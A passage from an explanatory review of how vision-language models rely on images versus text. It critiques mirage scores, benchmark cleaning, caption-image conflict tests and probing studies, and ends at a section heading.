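Each model averaged between 70% and 80%. Benchmark averages ranged from 60% to 99%, and Asadi and colleagues place the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

GPT-5.1 correctly answered 829 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions (47.9%) without images and 76.0% with them. Its mirage score, which is its accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them, is 63%. Any score above 50% means that the model's accuracy without images is greater than the gain from adding them, which here was 28.1 percentage points.

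Asadi and colleagues state that, for every model on every benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. Their own counts contradict this for Gemini-3-Pro on two benchmarks. The model correctly answered 32.2% of MicroVQA questions without images and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.6 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, its accuracy rose from 37.9% to 77.8%, a gain of 39.9 points.

A bigger problem is that the mirage score includes lucky guesses. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and the text doesn't help with any of them. Without images, any model gets about 25 right by luck. A model that gets 50 right with images has a mirage score of 25/50, or 50%, and a weaker one that gets 40 right has a score of 25/40, or 62.5%. The weaker model has the higher score because it makes less use of the images, even though the text helped neither model.

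Asadi and colleagues do not correct for this. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, subtract the accuracy expected from guessing, c, from both numbers:

Corrected score = (accuracy without images − c) / (accuracy with images − c)

Both models in the example then score zero. The correction also changes real results. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the uncorrected ratio is 83% on BLINK, a test of visual perception, and 85% on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams. After correction, these fall to 27% and 66%, so the text helps the model much more on MathVerse than on BLINK.

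The table applies the same correction to three of the benchmarks in *Mirage*. The value of c is 25% for MMMU-Pro, which has four options, and 20% for the other two, which have five options, A to E. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 63 | 45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 73 | 57 |
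| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 55 | 35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 67 | 52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 75 | 64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 49 | 31 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.2 | 68.8 | 47 | 25 |

Even after the correction, the models can still earn a large part of these scores without the images. But that part is smaller than the 70–80% that Asadi and colleagues emphasise. Gemini-3-Pro, the newest of the three models, depends on the images most.

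For these three models, the average mirage score is about 63% on each benchmark, so the two specialist benchmarks don't look more vulnerable than MMMU-Pro. Some of the very high medical scores may be due to VQA-RAD's yes/no questions, where guessing gives about 50%. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. A text-only model scored 55.3% on its questions, which is 80% of the 68.8% scored by the VLM Gemma-4-26B. But answering "no" to every question would score 52.0%, so the text-only model had learned almost nothing useful from the wording.

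### Removing every question that a model can guess

Asadi and colleagues propose a clean-up method called B-Clean. Each model under comparison answers the benchmark without images, and the researchers then delete every question that any model got right. With GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, this left 428 of 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA. The ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks.

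Lucky guesses could account for much of this deletion. If three models guess independently on four-option questions, at least one will be right on about 58% of the questions (1 − 0.75³). B-Clean deleted 75% of MMMU-Pro, which is more than guessing alone would explain, but not all of the deleted questions can be answered from the text.

B-Clean also discards questions on which the image mattered. Gemini-3-Pro answered about 717 MicroVQA questions correctly with images, but only about 56 of them survived the clean-up. It had answered only 335 questions correctly without images, so at least 326 of the 661 removed questions were ones it got right only with the image. B-Clean removed them because another model had answered them correctly without it. Asadi and colleagues say the cleaned scores are only good for comparing the models used in the cleaning, which seems right.

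The prompt also affects how well models do without images. They do worse when told to guess, so designers who use such a prompt to filter out questions that models can answer from the text may miss some. Gemini-3-Pro did better without images when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that it had learned something about the benchmark itself.

### Training a blind model on the test

A model can also learn a benchmark's patterns from similar questions. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On ReXVQA's held-out test questions, it beat every frontier VLM they compared and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The comparison is uneven because the small model had learned from the benchmark's training questions and the radiologists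 had not. The result is strong evidence that answers in ReXVQA can be guessed from the wording, but it doesn't show that the other models ignored the X-rays.

Many benchmarks have no training questions. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, show how designers can look for such patterns in the test itself before they release it:

1. Divide the test questions at random into five parts.
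2. Train a text-only model on the questions, options and correct answers in four parts.
3. Test it on the fifth part.
4. Repeat until every part has served as the fifth.

The model never trains on the question it is answering, so any improvement over its score before training comes from patterns the questions share. Brown and colleagues used Qwen2-7B and scored it by the average probability it gave to the correct option or, for questions that ask for a number, by how close its answer was to the correct one. They calculated the gains from unrounded scores.

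| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU (multiple choice) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |

VSI-Bench asks about the number, size and arrangement of objects in videos of rooms, and CV-Bench asks similar questions about images. Both use templates, and some answers are much more common than others. More than half of the counting answers in VSI-Bench are "2". In CV-Bench, 64 questions ask whether books or another object is closer, and the right answer is the books in 60 of them. Dishwashers are nearly all about 90 centimetres in their longest dimension, so a model can estimate the size of one it hasn't seen.

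On MMMU, by contrast, training on the benchmark's text hardly helped Qwen2-7B, yet GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image. Brown and colleagues conclude that models succeed without the image mostly by using knowledge acquired before the test. That knowledge could include memory of the questions, which are public.

A text-only test without training would miss the difference between MMStar and VSI-Bench. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored near chance on both MMStar and VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, with 25.5 on the latter. Training raised its score by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions.

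These patterns can make training on images look more effective than it is. Brown and colleagues trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 questions about other rooms, made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with video and by 18.8 points without it. They then wrote filters by hand to remove 2,768 of the 5,130 test questions, mainly those with predictable answers, and released the rest as VSI-Bench-Debiased. On this version, the trained model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without video, but only from 57.1 to 48.7 with it, so the gap between the two grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 points on average, which shows that the increase depended on which questions were removed. For most of the other models tested, though, the gap changed little.

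A small gain does not prove that a benchmark has no exploitable patterns, because a stronger model might find some that Qwen2-7B missed. The measurement is also noisy, with gains between 13 and 18 points across repeated runs on CV-Bench. Because the blind model trains on correct answers from the same test, a large gain shows that a VLM could exploit such patterns but does not show that any particular VLM does.

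### Why a text-only score is not a measure of looking

Text researchers met this problem earlier. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first supports the second. Models trained on the second sentence alone do surprisingly well, so researchers suspected that models trained on both ignore the first. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested this by editing the first sentence so that the correct answer changed. Models trained on both sentences still used the first, even when the second pointed strongly to the old answer.

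Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, found more mixed results across ten datasets. They replaced one part of the input with the same part of an unrelated example and counted how often the model changed its answer. On three reading comprehension datasets, models changed their answers more than 95% of the time when the passage was replaced, even though models trained on only part of the input had done well on those datasets. On MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the rate was only 47% to 82%. High scores on partial input therefore occurred both where models nearly always responded to the replacement and where they often did not.

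They also swapped images on VQA v2. Two older models, BLIP and ViLT, changed their answers 65% and 64% of the time. In a small manual check, the old answer was still right for the new image in 4 of 25 cases, so even a model that always used the image would have kept some of its answers. Still, these models apparently ignored the change of image on a substantial minority of questions, which a text-only score could not have shown.

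Swapping images also has the advantage that the model still gets a normal photograph. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* that standard training data contain no examples of missing or blank images, so training never determines how a model should respond to them. How the image is removed can also change the result. Ye and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems and got 17.5% accuracy with the real image, 9.0% with a grey canvas and 6.8% with no image at all. The mirage score would be 51% with the grey canvas and 39% with no image. Lee and colleagues' white images also lowered scores on VLind-Bench's knowledge test, which in principle needs no picture.

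A low text-only score is also ambiguous, because a model can get one by declining to answer. Ahmed and colleagues trained VLMs to decline when the image was blank or unrelated to the question. On MMStar, this reduced the share of mirages from 38.0% to 5.2%, while accuracy with the correct images changed by no more than one point. Such training would lower a model's mirage score without making the benchmark's questions harder to guess.

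Average scores also don't show which answers changed when the images were added. Two models could both score 50% without images and 70% with them, but one might gain 20 questions in every hundred and lose none, while the other gains 40 and loses 20 that it had answered correctly from the text. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, therefore sorts each of its 2,579 questions with images into four groups: right both times, right only with the image, right only without it, and wrong both times. Being right both times still doesn't show whether the model used the image.

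### What counterfactual images add

A counterfactual image supports a different answer from the one the text suggests, so a correct answer is much better evidence that the model used the image. ViSiP-Bench's prior adherence rate combines unusual images with a text-only test.

Ye and colleagues achieve a similar separation with pairs of plots. Both plots in a pair come with the same question, but one point is in a different place, which changes the right answer. A model must answer both versions correctly, so one that gives a fixed answer without using the images always fails. Without images, Gemma-3 kept about three-quarters of its accuracy on one set of ordinary open-ended questions and InternVL3-9B kept about half, but both scored zero on the pairs. How much a model appears to rely on images therefore depends on the questions.

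Counterfactual images can correct a misleading impression from the text-only test. On ViLP's counterfactual items, the pictures raised GPT-4o's accuracy from zero to 66%, even though its results on the ordinary pictures amount to a mirage score of 101%, which would suggest that it never uses the picture. The text-only test is still needed to show how much of a score on MMMU or a radiology benchmark comes from the wording.

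## Giving the model text that contradicts the image

Unlike a text-only test, a modality conflict test keeps the image and adds text that supports a different answer. In one item from *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) showed models a photograph of a pizza with green pepper on it and asked which green vegetable was on the pizza. The accompanying text described green broccoli florets instead. A model answers "pepper" if it follows the photograph and "broccoli" if it follows the text.

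Pepper is a more common pizza topping than broccoli, so a model that answers "broccoli" is probably not relying on a language prior. It has followed a sentence in the prompt over both the picture and its general knowledge of pizza. A model can be prone to following false text without being prone to relying on language priors, or the reverse. In most of Deng and colleagues' tests, false text misled Claude Sonnet least. Yet a later version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was one of the five models that, on average, gave mostly canonical answers on VLMBias.

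### True, false and irrelevant text

Deng and colleagues used 5,500 questions. They took 1,000 each from VQA v2, DocVQA (scanned documents) and MathVista (mathematics with pictures), and 2,500 from a task in which the model identifies the brand behind a web page. They asked each question with three kinds of text:

- Matching text, which supports the right answer
- Corrupted text, which supports a wrong answer
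- Irrelevant text, usually a passage from Wikipedia

GPT-4o wrote the matching and corrupted texts for the first three datasets. The prompt warned models that the text might be wrong.

The researchers also recorded what each model answered from the picture alone and from the text alone. On the items where those two answers differed, they calculated the text preference ratio (TPR):

TPR = share of answers that follow the text / (share that follow the text + share that follow the picture)

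If a model follows the text on 30 of 100 such items, the image on 60 and neither on 10, its TPR is 30/90, or 33%. The table gives results for VQA v2 in percent.

| Model | Accuracy, no text | Accuracy, matching text | Accuracy, corrupted text | TPR, matching text | TPR, corrupted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 | 77.9 | 68.2 | 49.9 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 89.3 | 70.8 | 69.0 | 27.1 |
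| GPT-4o mini | 69.8 | 87.5 | 51.6 | 89.2 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 85.5 | 92.8 | 50.8 | 13.2 | 29.2 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 76.3 | 88.6 | 49.3 | 88.3 | 59.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 79.5 | 92.3 | 28.7 | 86.3 | 85.5 |

Deng and colleagues call this pattern "blind faith in text". The name fits LLaVA-NeXT 7B, which followed false text about as often as true text. It fits GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet much less well, because they followed true text far more often.

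The TPR leaves out answers that match neither source, so it can understate the effect of corrupted text. Corrupted text lowered Qwen2-VL's accuracy by 35 points and Molmo's by 27, but Qwen2-VL's TPR was only half of Molmo's. Some corrupted texts also failed to mislead. When three of the models were given only the corrupted text, they still answered correctly 16% to 19% of the time.

The preference for text depended heavily on the task. GPT-4o's TPR with corrupted text was 49% on MathVista but below 1% on the web pages. It solved only 59% of the MathVista problems from the picture alone. The corrupted text for the web pages was each page's own text with an invented brand name added, a trick that phishing sites can use to avoid detection. Although the prompt named the screenshot as the primary source, Molmo's accuracy on the web pages fell from 87.4% to 41.4%.

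Deng and colleagues suggest that the cause is an imbalance in the training data. For a model trained on N text-only examples and M examples with images, they derive an upper bound on the expected error for each kind of data. The bound for image data includes the term N/(N + M) × ε, where ε reflects how much the model's error can differ between the two kinds of data. The bound for text includes M/(N + M) × ε. Since N is usually much larger than M, the bound is looser for images. The proof only weakly supports their explanation, because a looser bound does not mean that the actual error is larger, and a larger error on images would not by itself make a model follow a false caption.

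### Conflicts that every model can understand

A model might follow the text only because it can't interpret the picture. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to rule this out in *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs* with MC², a benchmark of 2,000 conflicts in eight categories, such as colour, counting and sentiment. Language models wrote the conflicting texts, two older VLMs helped select items that could be answered from either source alone, and three people checked each item. Every model in the study was over 95% accurate when given only the picture or only the text.

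Each question has two options, one supported by each source. Models answer it twice, with the options in a different order, and the researchers discard the item if the answer changes. They then calculate

Vision Ratio = share of answers that follow the picture / (share that follow the picture + share that follow the text)

The Vision Ratio was 13.4% for LLaVA-1.5 7B, 16.3% for Qwen2-VL 7B and 26.3% for LLaVA-OneVision 7B. Most of the other models also followed the text more often than the image. Zhang and colleagues name Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 as the exceptions. Qwen2.5-VL 7B had a ratio of 59.6%, but only the larger versions of InternVL3 followed the image more often. Its 14B model had a ratio of 55.0%, compared with 41.2% for the 9B model.

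Zhang and colleagues say that their design removes the influence of the model's own knowledge, but one of their sample items suggests that it doesn't do so completely. The picture shows white trees, the text describes green ones, and the question asks what colour the trees are. A model that answers "green" could be following the text, its language prior or both. Another sample asks what can hang on a bus's front rack. The picture supports "bikes", while the text describes a rack for surfing equipment. A rack could hold either, so the text doesn't clearly contradict the picture.

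The researchers also report that the Vision Ratio "aligns with human preference". Three annotators read models' explanations of 100 items and judged which source each model had relied on. Their judgements differed from the automatic scores by 2.7 percentage points on average. This supports the scoring method but, despite the word "preference", does not show which source people would have followed.

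Across ten models, the Vision Ratio had a rank correlation of 0.964 with average accuracy on seven ordinary visual benchmarks. Models that are better at interpreting pictures therefore tend to follow the picture more when the text contradicts it. One model may be much more confident than another even when both answer correctly from a picture, and a 95% accuracy threshold does not remove that difference.

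### The same models on four benchmarks

A model with a fixed preference for images or text should score similarly across conflict benchmarks. In *Beyond Modality Preference*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested four models on four such benchmarks. The paper is mainly about steering the attention heads that settle conflicts, but the table shows its results without steering, converted to Vision Ratios in percent.

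| Model | MMCD | MC² | CLASH | CorrelationQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 93 | 53 | 70 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 7 | 37 | 53 | 32 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 98 | 38 | 48 | 29 |
| InternVL3 8B | 37 | 35 | 65 | 27 |

LLaVA-OneVision almost always followed the picture on MMCD but usually followed the text on MC². It had the highest ratio of the four models on MMCD and the lowest on CLASH, so the models' ranking also depends on the benchmark. All four leaned towards text on CorrelationQA, but a low ratio is good there because the pictures are misleading and the original answer key is based on the text.

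Results can differ even on the same benchmark. On MC², Qwen2.5-VL 7B favored the image in Zhang and colleagues' study, with an image-preference score of 59.6%, but favored the text in Pan and colleagues' later study, where the score was 37%. The researchers probably asked or scored the questions differently, because the model's accuracy from the image alone was over 95% in the first study but only 84% in the second. A claim that Qwen2.5-VL "prefers images" therefore needs to specify the benchmark and the procedure.

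### Making each source less reliable

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) offer an explanation for some of this variation in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*. They used 2,765 conflicts between text and image, covering documents, everyday photographs and real-world scenes. They made 36 versions of each item by combining six levels of image blur, from none to very strong, with six levels of text corruption, replacing between 0% and 100% of the words with random ones.

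Four small open models moved towards the text's answer as the blur increased, and towards the picture's answer as more of the words became random. The average preference shifted gradually in most cases, but for documents, slight blur was enough to switch Qwen3.5 4B from the picture to the text.

Barua and colleagues describe the preference with this formula:

s_J = β_T × e_T + β_V × e_V + π₀

Its terms are:

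- s_J: the log-odds of the text's answer over the picture's answer when the model has both sources. Zero means the two answers are equally likely, and a positive number favours the text.
- π₀: the same log-odds when the model has only the question. This is its prior.
- e_T: how far the text alone moves the log-odds away from π₀.
- e_V: how far the picture alone moves them, usually in the negative direction.
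- β_T and β_V: the weights the model gives to the text and the picture when it has both.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule if the text and the picture are independent evidence about the answer. An ideally calibrated observer would give both a weight of 1, so each source would count as much in combination as it does alone. A model is "biased" if its weights are unequal, and it favours text if β_T is greater than β_V, whether or not its answer is right.

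Qwen3.5 4B's average values for the real-world scenes show how the terms interact. The text evidence is 4.77 with a weight of 0.48, the picture evidence is −1.65 with a weight of 0.71, and the prior is −0.10. This gives

s_J = 0.48 × 4.77 + 0.71 × (−1.65) − 0.10 ≈ 1.0

Log-odds of 1.0 mean the text's answer has a probability of about 73%. The model weights the picture about one and a half times as heavily as the text, but the text's answer is still more likely because the text evidence is almost three times as strong.

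The researchers fitted the weights on items with at most one degraded source and predicted the results for new items with both sources degraded. The formula explained 80% to 86% of the variation in s_J for three models and 69% for Gemma 3 4B. A rule that follows the more confident source did much worse, which is good evidence that these models combine the two sources. The weights worked almost as well when the researchers blacked out pixels and made the texts vaguer instead.

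With undamaged inputs, the text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the picture evidence for all four models. Barua and colleagues conclude that "blind faith in text" results largely from stronger text evidence. That's plausible, since the texts usually state the answer outright, while the model has to work it out from the picture. But they measure evidence by the model's own confidence. A model that is too ready to believe any caption would also have a high e_T, so some excessive trust may be counted as strong evidence. The researchers also shrank the document scans to about a fifteenth of their original pixel count on average, which probably weakened the picture evidence before they added any blur.

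The formula predicts the relative probability of two fixed answers, not what a model would write. When the models reasoned first and then chose between the same two answers, their choice matched the sign of s_J in 75% to 82% of the cases the researchers kept.

Pan and colleagues tested how blurring the picture changes a model's answers. When Qwen3-VL 8B was given only the picture, the second-strongest blur only lowered its accuracy from 85% to 77%. When the model was also given conflicting text, the same blur lowered the share of answers that followed the picture from 47% to 14%. The additive formula would explain the larger drop. The picture and the text had almost equal influence before the blurring, so a modest loss of visual evidence could change many answers.

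### Which source comes last

The order of the inputs matters too. In *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three models 480 photographs with false descriptions and told them to answer from the photograph. The instruction always came first and the question last, while the photograph and description switched places between them. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the photograph.

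| Model and image source | Picture alone | Picture, then text | Text, then picture | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, GQA | 91.5 | 28.3 | 45.0 | +16.7 |
| Idefics3 8B, GQA | 89.6 | 41.0 | 67.7 | +26.7 |
| Pixtral 12B, GQA | 91.5 | 23.5 | 35.6 | +12.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, VQA v2 | 99.2 | 70.0 | 85.0 | +15.0 |
| Idefics3 8B, VQA v2 | 97.5 | 66.9 | 95.0 | +28.1 |
| Pixtral 12B, VQA v2 | 97.1 | 61.7 | 75.8 | +14.2 |

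Putting the picture last helped by 12 to 28 points in every case. For Idefics3 on VQA v2, it removed nearly all of the harm from the false text. For the other two models, much of the harm remained, so order explains only part of their reliance on text. With unrelated descriptions, changing the order moved the results by less than three points in either direction, so the benefit of putting the picture last depends on the text contradicting it.

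This seems to contradict Deng and colleagues, who found that Phi-3.5 followed the text more when the text came before the picture. Li and colleagues traced the difference to the layout of the prompt. In Deng and colleagues' test, the task instructions and the warning about unreliable text moved together with the text. When Li and colleagues used that layout with Qwen2.5-VL 3B, moving the picture last reduced picture answers from 42.6% to 28.9%, which matches the earlier pattern. In Li and colleagues' own layout, moving the picture last raised picture answers from 14.9% to 32.6%.

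Those two results also differ in the wording of the prompt and the form of the answers. A closer comparison used the original instructions and warning but always put them at the start. Putting the picture last then raised the share of answers that followed the picture by 9.5 points, whereas in the original layout it lowered that share by 28.6 points. This is good evidence that the position of the instructions can reverse the result, at least for this model. The paper is unclear about whether this comparison used 20 items or 807, so the exact size of the reversal is uncertain.

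The order of the image and text may also have affected Barua and colleagues' weights. They always put the image first, which tends to favour the text, according to Li and colleagues' results. Refitting the weights with the order reversed would show how much of the apparent bias comes from the order.

### The same passage as text and as a picture

In most conflict tests, the text is a sentence and the picture is a photograph, so the two differ in content and clarity as well as modality. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) instead presented written passages both as text and as rendered images, so the words were identical in both forms.

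In the single-evidence setting, the passage contradicts what the model already believes. The researchers asked each model a factual question five times without a passage and kept the question only if all five answers agreed. They then supplied a passage that supported a different answer, either as text or as an image. The image-over-text gap is

G = (I − T) / (I + T) × 100

Here I is how often the model adopts the passage's answer when the passage is an image, and T is how often it does so when the passage is text. If I is 60% and T is 50%, G is about 9.

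On each of the two datasets, nine of the 13 models had a positive gap, meaning that they adopted the passage's answer more often when the passage was an image. The gap was small for most open models, between −3 and +9 on one dataset and mostly in a similar range on the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest gap, 42.9 on one dataset, so it adopted the passage's answer 2.5 times as often when the passage was an image. G is a relative measure, so it does not measure how often a model adopted the passage's answer overall.

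Both LLaVA models showed the opposite pattern on both datasets. This may be because they are worse at reading text in images, and a model that can't read a rendered passage has to rely on its own knowledge. In Deng and colleagues' tests on scanned documents, LLaVA-NeXT, another name for the same model family, scored 54% to 64%, while Qwen2-VL 7B scored 90.5%.

Lee, Yoon and Kim also gave models two different false passages at once, one as text and one as an image. Which one the models followed often depended on the order. On one dataset, InternVL3 8B had a gap of −93 when the image came first and +59 when it came last. Eight of the 13 models reversed their preference when the order changed on that dataset, and six did on the other. The LLaVA models preferred the text in either order. Many of the other models' results agree with Li and colleagues' finding that the later source has an advantage,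 even though the images here contain only words.

This casts doubt on the claim that VLMs generally favor text over images. But the answer is written out in a picture of a paragraph, just as it is in the paragraph itself, so a preference for such pictures is only weak evidence about how models handle photographs.

### When following the text is an error

If the user asks about the picture, following a false caption is an error. Li and colleagues' prompt explicitly asks about the picture, yet when the picture came first, their models gave the picture's answer only 24% to 70% of the time. When Pan and colleagues told their four models to answer according to the image, the models still gave the text's answer to 28% to 50% of MC² questions. These results are better evidence of a fault than a low Vision Ratio from a neutral prompt, because the models had a clear instruction and often didn't follow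 it.

Even without such an instruction, the task can determine whether the model should favor the image or the text. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a medical scan is the main evidence for a diagnosis, and the patient's details are background. Likewise, a driving system should prioritize what its cameras show over a navigation instruction that would be dangerous to follow.

In other cases, neither source has priority. One of Barua and colleagues' items pairs an image of a clear blue sky with text describing an overcast grey one, then asks, "What color is the sky?" Their study treats neither answer as correct. A person who received both might guess that the caption belonged to a different photograph, or that the photograph came from a different day. If the picture is badly blurred, it may be sensible to rely on the caption.

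Whether it pays to trust text also depends on how often the text is true. Suppose that a share r of captions match the picture and the rest are false. Supplying captions then leaves a model's accuracy unchanged when

r × accuracy with matching text + (1 − r) × accuracy with corrupted text = accuracy without text

Deng and colleagues' figures for VQA v2 put the break-even point at about 80% true captions for LLaVA-NeXT 7B, 83% for Qwen2-VL 7B and 41% for GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet gained slightly even from false text, so it has no break-even point. Real captions would probably help less than the matching texts did, because GPT-4o wrote those to answer the questions. Still, a test that uses only false captions can make a useful reliance on text look like a defect. Including matching texts, as Deng and colleagues did, shows whether a model distinguishes good text from bad.

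A model could also point out the disagreement. Li and colleagues recommend this before high-risk actions. If an answer changes when the sources swap places, the system could flag the conflict or ask the user. In the pizza example, the model could usefully reply that the caption mentions broccoli but the photograph shows pepper. Most of these scores give no credit for such a reply. The Vision Ratio excludes uncertain answers, and Barua and colleagues' formula compares only the two answers that the sources support.

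## What happens inside the model when image and knowledge conflict

A wrong count can't show whether a VLM missed a dog's fifth leg or registered it and answered "four" anyway, so researchers also examine the numbers that a model computes on the way to its answer. This is possible only with open models. There are four main methods:

- Linear probes: researchers train a simple classifier on the model's internal vectors. If it can tell four-legged animals from five-legged ones, the vectors contain something that separates them.
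- Attention weights: components called attention heads move information between tokens, and the weights show how much each head takes from each token.
- Activation patching: researchers copy an internal state from one run of the model into another and check whether the answer changes.
- Ablation: researchers switch off a component and check which answers change.

Patching and ablation are better evidence of causes, because they intervene in the computation. Probes and attention weights only describe it.

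### Leg counts that a probe can read

Vo and colleagues trained probes on the small version of LLaVA-OneVision that could barely tell four rectangles from five. They generated 6,594 pictures of mammals with four or five legs, trained the probes on 5,598 of them and tested them on 696. They did the same with pictures of rectangles. The table shows accuracy in percent, where guessing would give 50%.

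| | Animals | Animals, cropped to the legs | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the image encoder's output | 95.26 | 95.98 | 99.42 |
| Probe after the projection | 91.24 | 93.39 | 98.41 |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.08 | 95.40 | 100.00 |
| The VLM's own answers | 49.71 | 41.95 | 65.52 |

Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and the language model overrides it with memorized knowledge. The results for animals fit this account, since the last layer still holds most of the information, but the results for rectangles fit it less well. There is no usual number of rectangles, yet the model answered only about two-thirds of those questions correctly, while a probe on its last layer got all of them right. A gap of 34 points between probe and answer can therefore arise without any prior. The gap for animals is 39 points, but the comparison may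 understate the effect of the prior because a model that always answers "four" cannot score below 50% on this test.

Even if a probe can read the number of legs, this also doesn't show that the language model can use that information. The probe learned from thousands of labelled examples of this distinction, whereas the VLM has to produce a number without such training. A successful probe may also not rely on the legs at all. As in VLMBias, an image generator added the extra legs to pictures of normal animals, and the editing may leave traces that a classifier can detect. Vo and colleagues could check this by having the generator edit something else, such as the tail, in the four-legged pictures.

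### Unused information without a conflict

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compares VLMs with their own image encoders on six visual tasks. In three of them, one picture has a marked point and a second picture has four, and the model must say which of the four corresponds to the point in the first picture. To test the encoder alone, the researchers compared its vector for the marked point with its vectors for the four candidates and chose the most similar. Of the six tasks, only the depth task required them to train anything.

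They used existing models, each pairing one of four encoders with the language model Vicuna. Training had not changed the encoders' weights, so any loss of accuracy had to arise later in the model. The table gives results in percent for one encoder, DINOv2.

| Task | Encoder alone | VLM | VLM with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching parts of similar objects | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Matching points in two views of a scene | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
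| Matching parts with the same function | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Choosing the closer of two objects | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Matching art styles | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Finding the picture with a different object | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

The VLM often did no better with the pictures than without them. On the four tasks for which Fu and colleagues report layer-by-layer results, the same comparison of vectors generally still worked inside the language model, so the information was still there. Adding up to ten trained vectors to the prompt helped only a little. According to the project page for *Hidden in plain sight*, retraining the language model helped more than retraining the encoder or the projection, which suggests the language model is the main bottleneck.

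The encoders have an advantage in the matching tasks because the researchers tell the readout where the points are, while the VLM has to find the points and their letters in the picture. The encoders have no such advantage in finding the picture with a different object, yet the VLM did no better on that task than with a blank image. Fu and colleagues found similar but smaller drops in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, which are now old models.

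Fu and colleagues also say that VLMs inherit the language priors of their language models. Their evidence is that a VLM chose each of the answers A, B, C and D about as often with a blank image as with the real ones. But this is a preference for certain letters rather than knowledge about the objects. As with the rectangles, the models failed to use the image even though no learned fact contradicted it.

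### More attention, slightly better counting

*CounterCount* marks the relevant parts of each altered picture, such as a parrot's legs, and measures the attention from the last token, where the model predicts its answer, to the visual tokens that cover those parts. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this attention was 35.2% higher on average when the model counted correctly than when it miscounted. In Gemma-3-4B, it was 19.6% higher.

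This is only a correlation, and some pictures may both attract more attention and make counting easier. For example, models do especially badly when an edit removes a part, which also leaves less to attend to.

The researchers therefore tried increasing the attention. In 5%, 7% or 10% of the heads, they doubled or tripled the weight on the marked parts before the model rescaled all the weights to add up to one. If those parts had 4% of a head's attention, tripling their weight would raise it to about 11%:

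(3 × 4) / (3 × 4 + 96) = 12/108 ≈ 11%

In half of the 12 settings they tried for each model, the researchers also hid the rest of the picture from these heads. Accuracy on the altered pictures rose by an average of 3.3 points across 14 open models, from 0.9 points for Gemma-4-31B to 5.8 for Qwen3-VL-8B. These gains are probably somewhat inflated because the researchers reported only the best setting for each model. Even so, they are small compared with the 42-point drop in accuracy between ordinary and altered pictures.

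*CounterCount* concludes that the evidence is partly available but models underuse it. The experiment supports this conclusion for a small share of the errors. In most other cases, the tokens may not contain the count in a form the model can use, in which case more attention to them would not help.

*Seeing but Not Believing* reports that the deeper layers of VLMs often attend to the right part of the image even when the answer is wrong, which suggests that misdirected attention is not the main problem. This finding is compatible with the *CounterCount* result, because attention can be lower for wrong answers and still reach the right place.

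There is better evidence that cues in the picture help trigger the prior. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* found that worked examples in the prompt shifted two models' attention away from these cues and towards the altered evidence. A shift in attention alone doesn't show what causes the errors, so the researchers also masked the visual tokens that carried the cues, which weakened the prior's influence.

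### Blue strawberries

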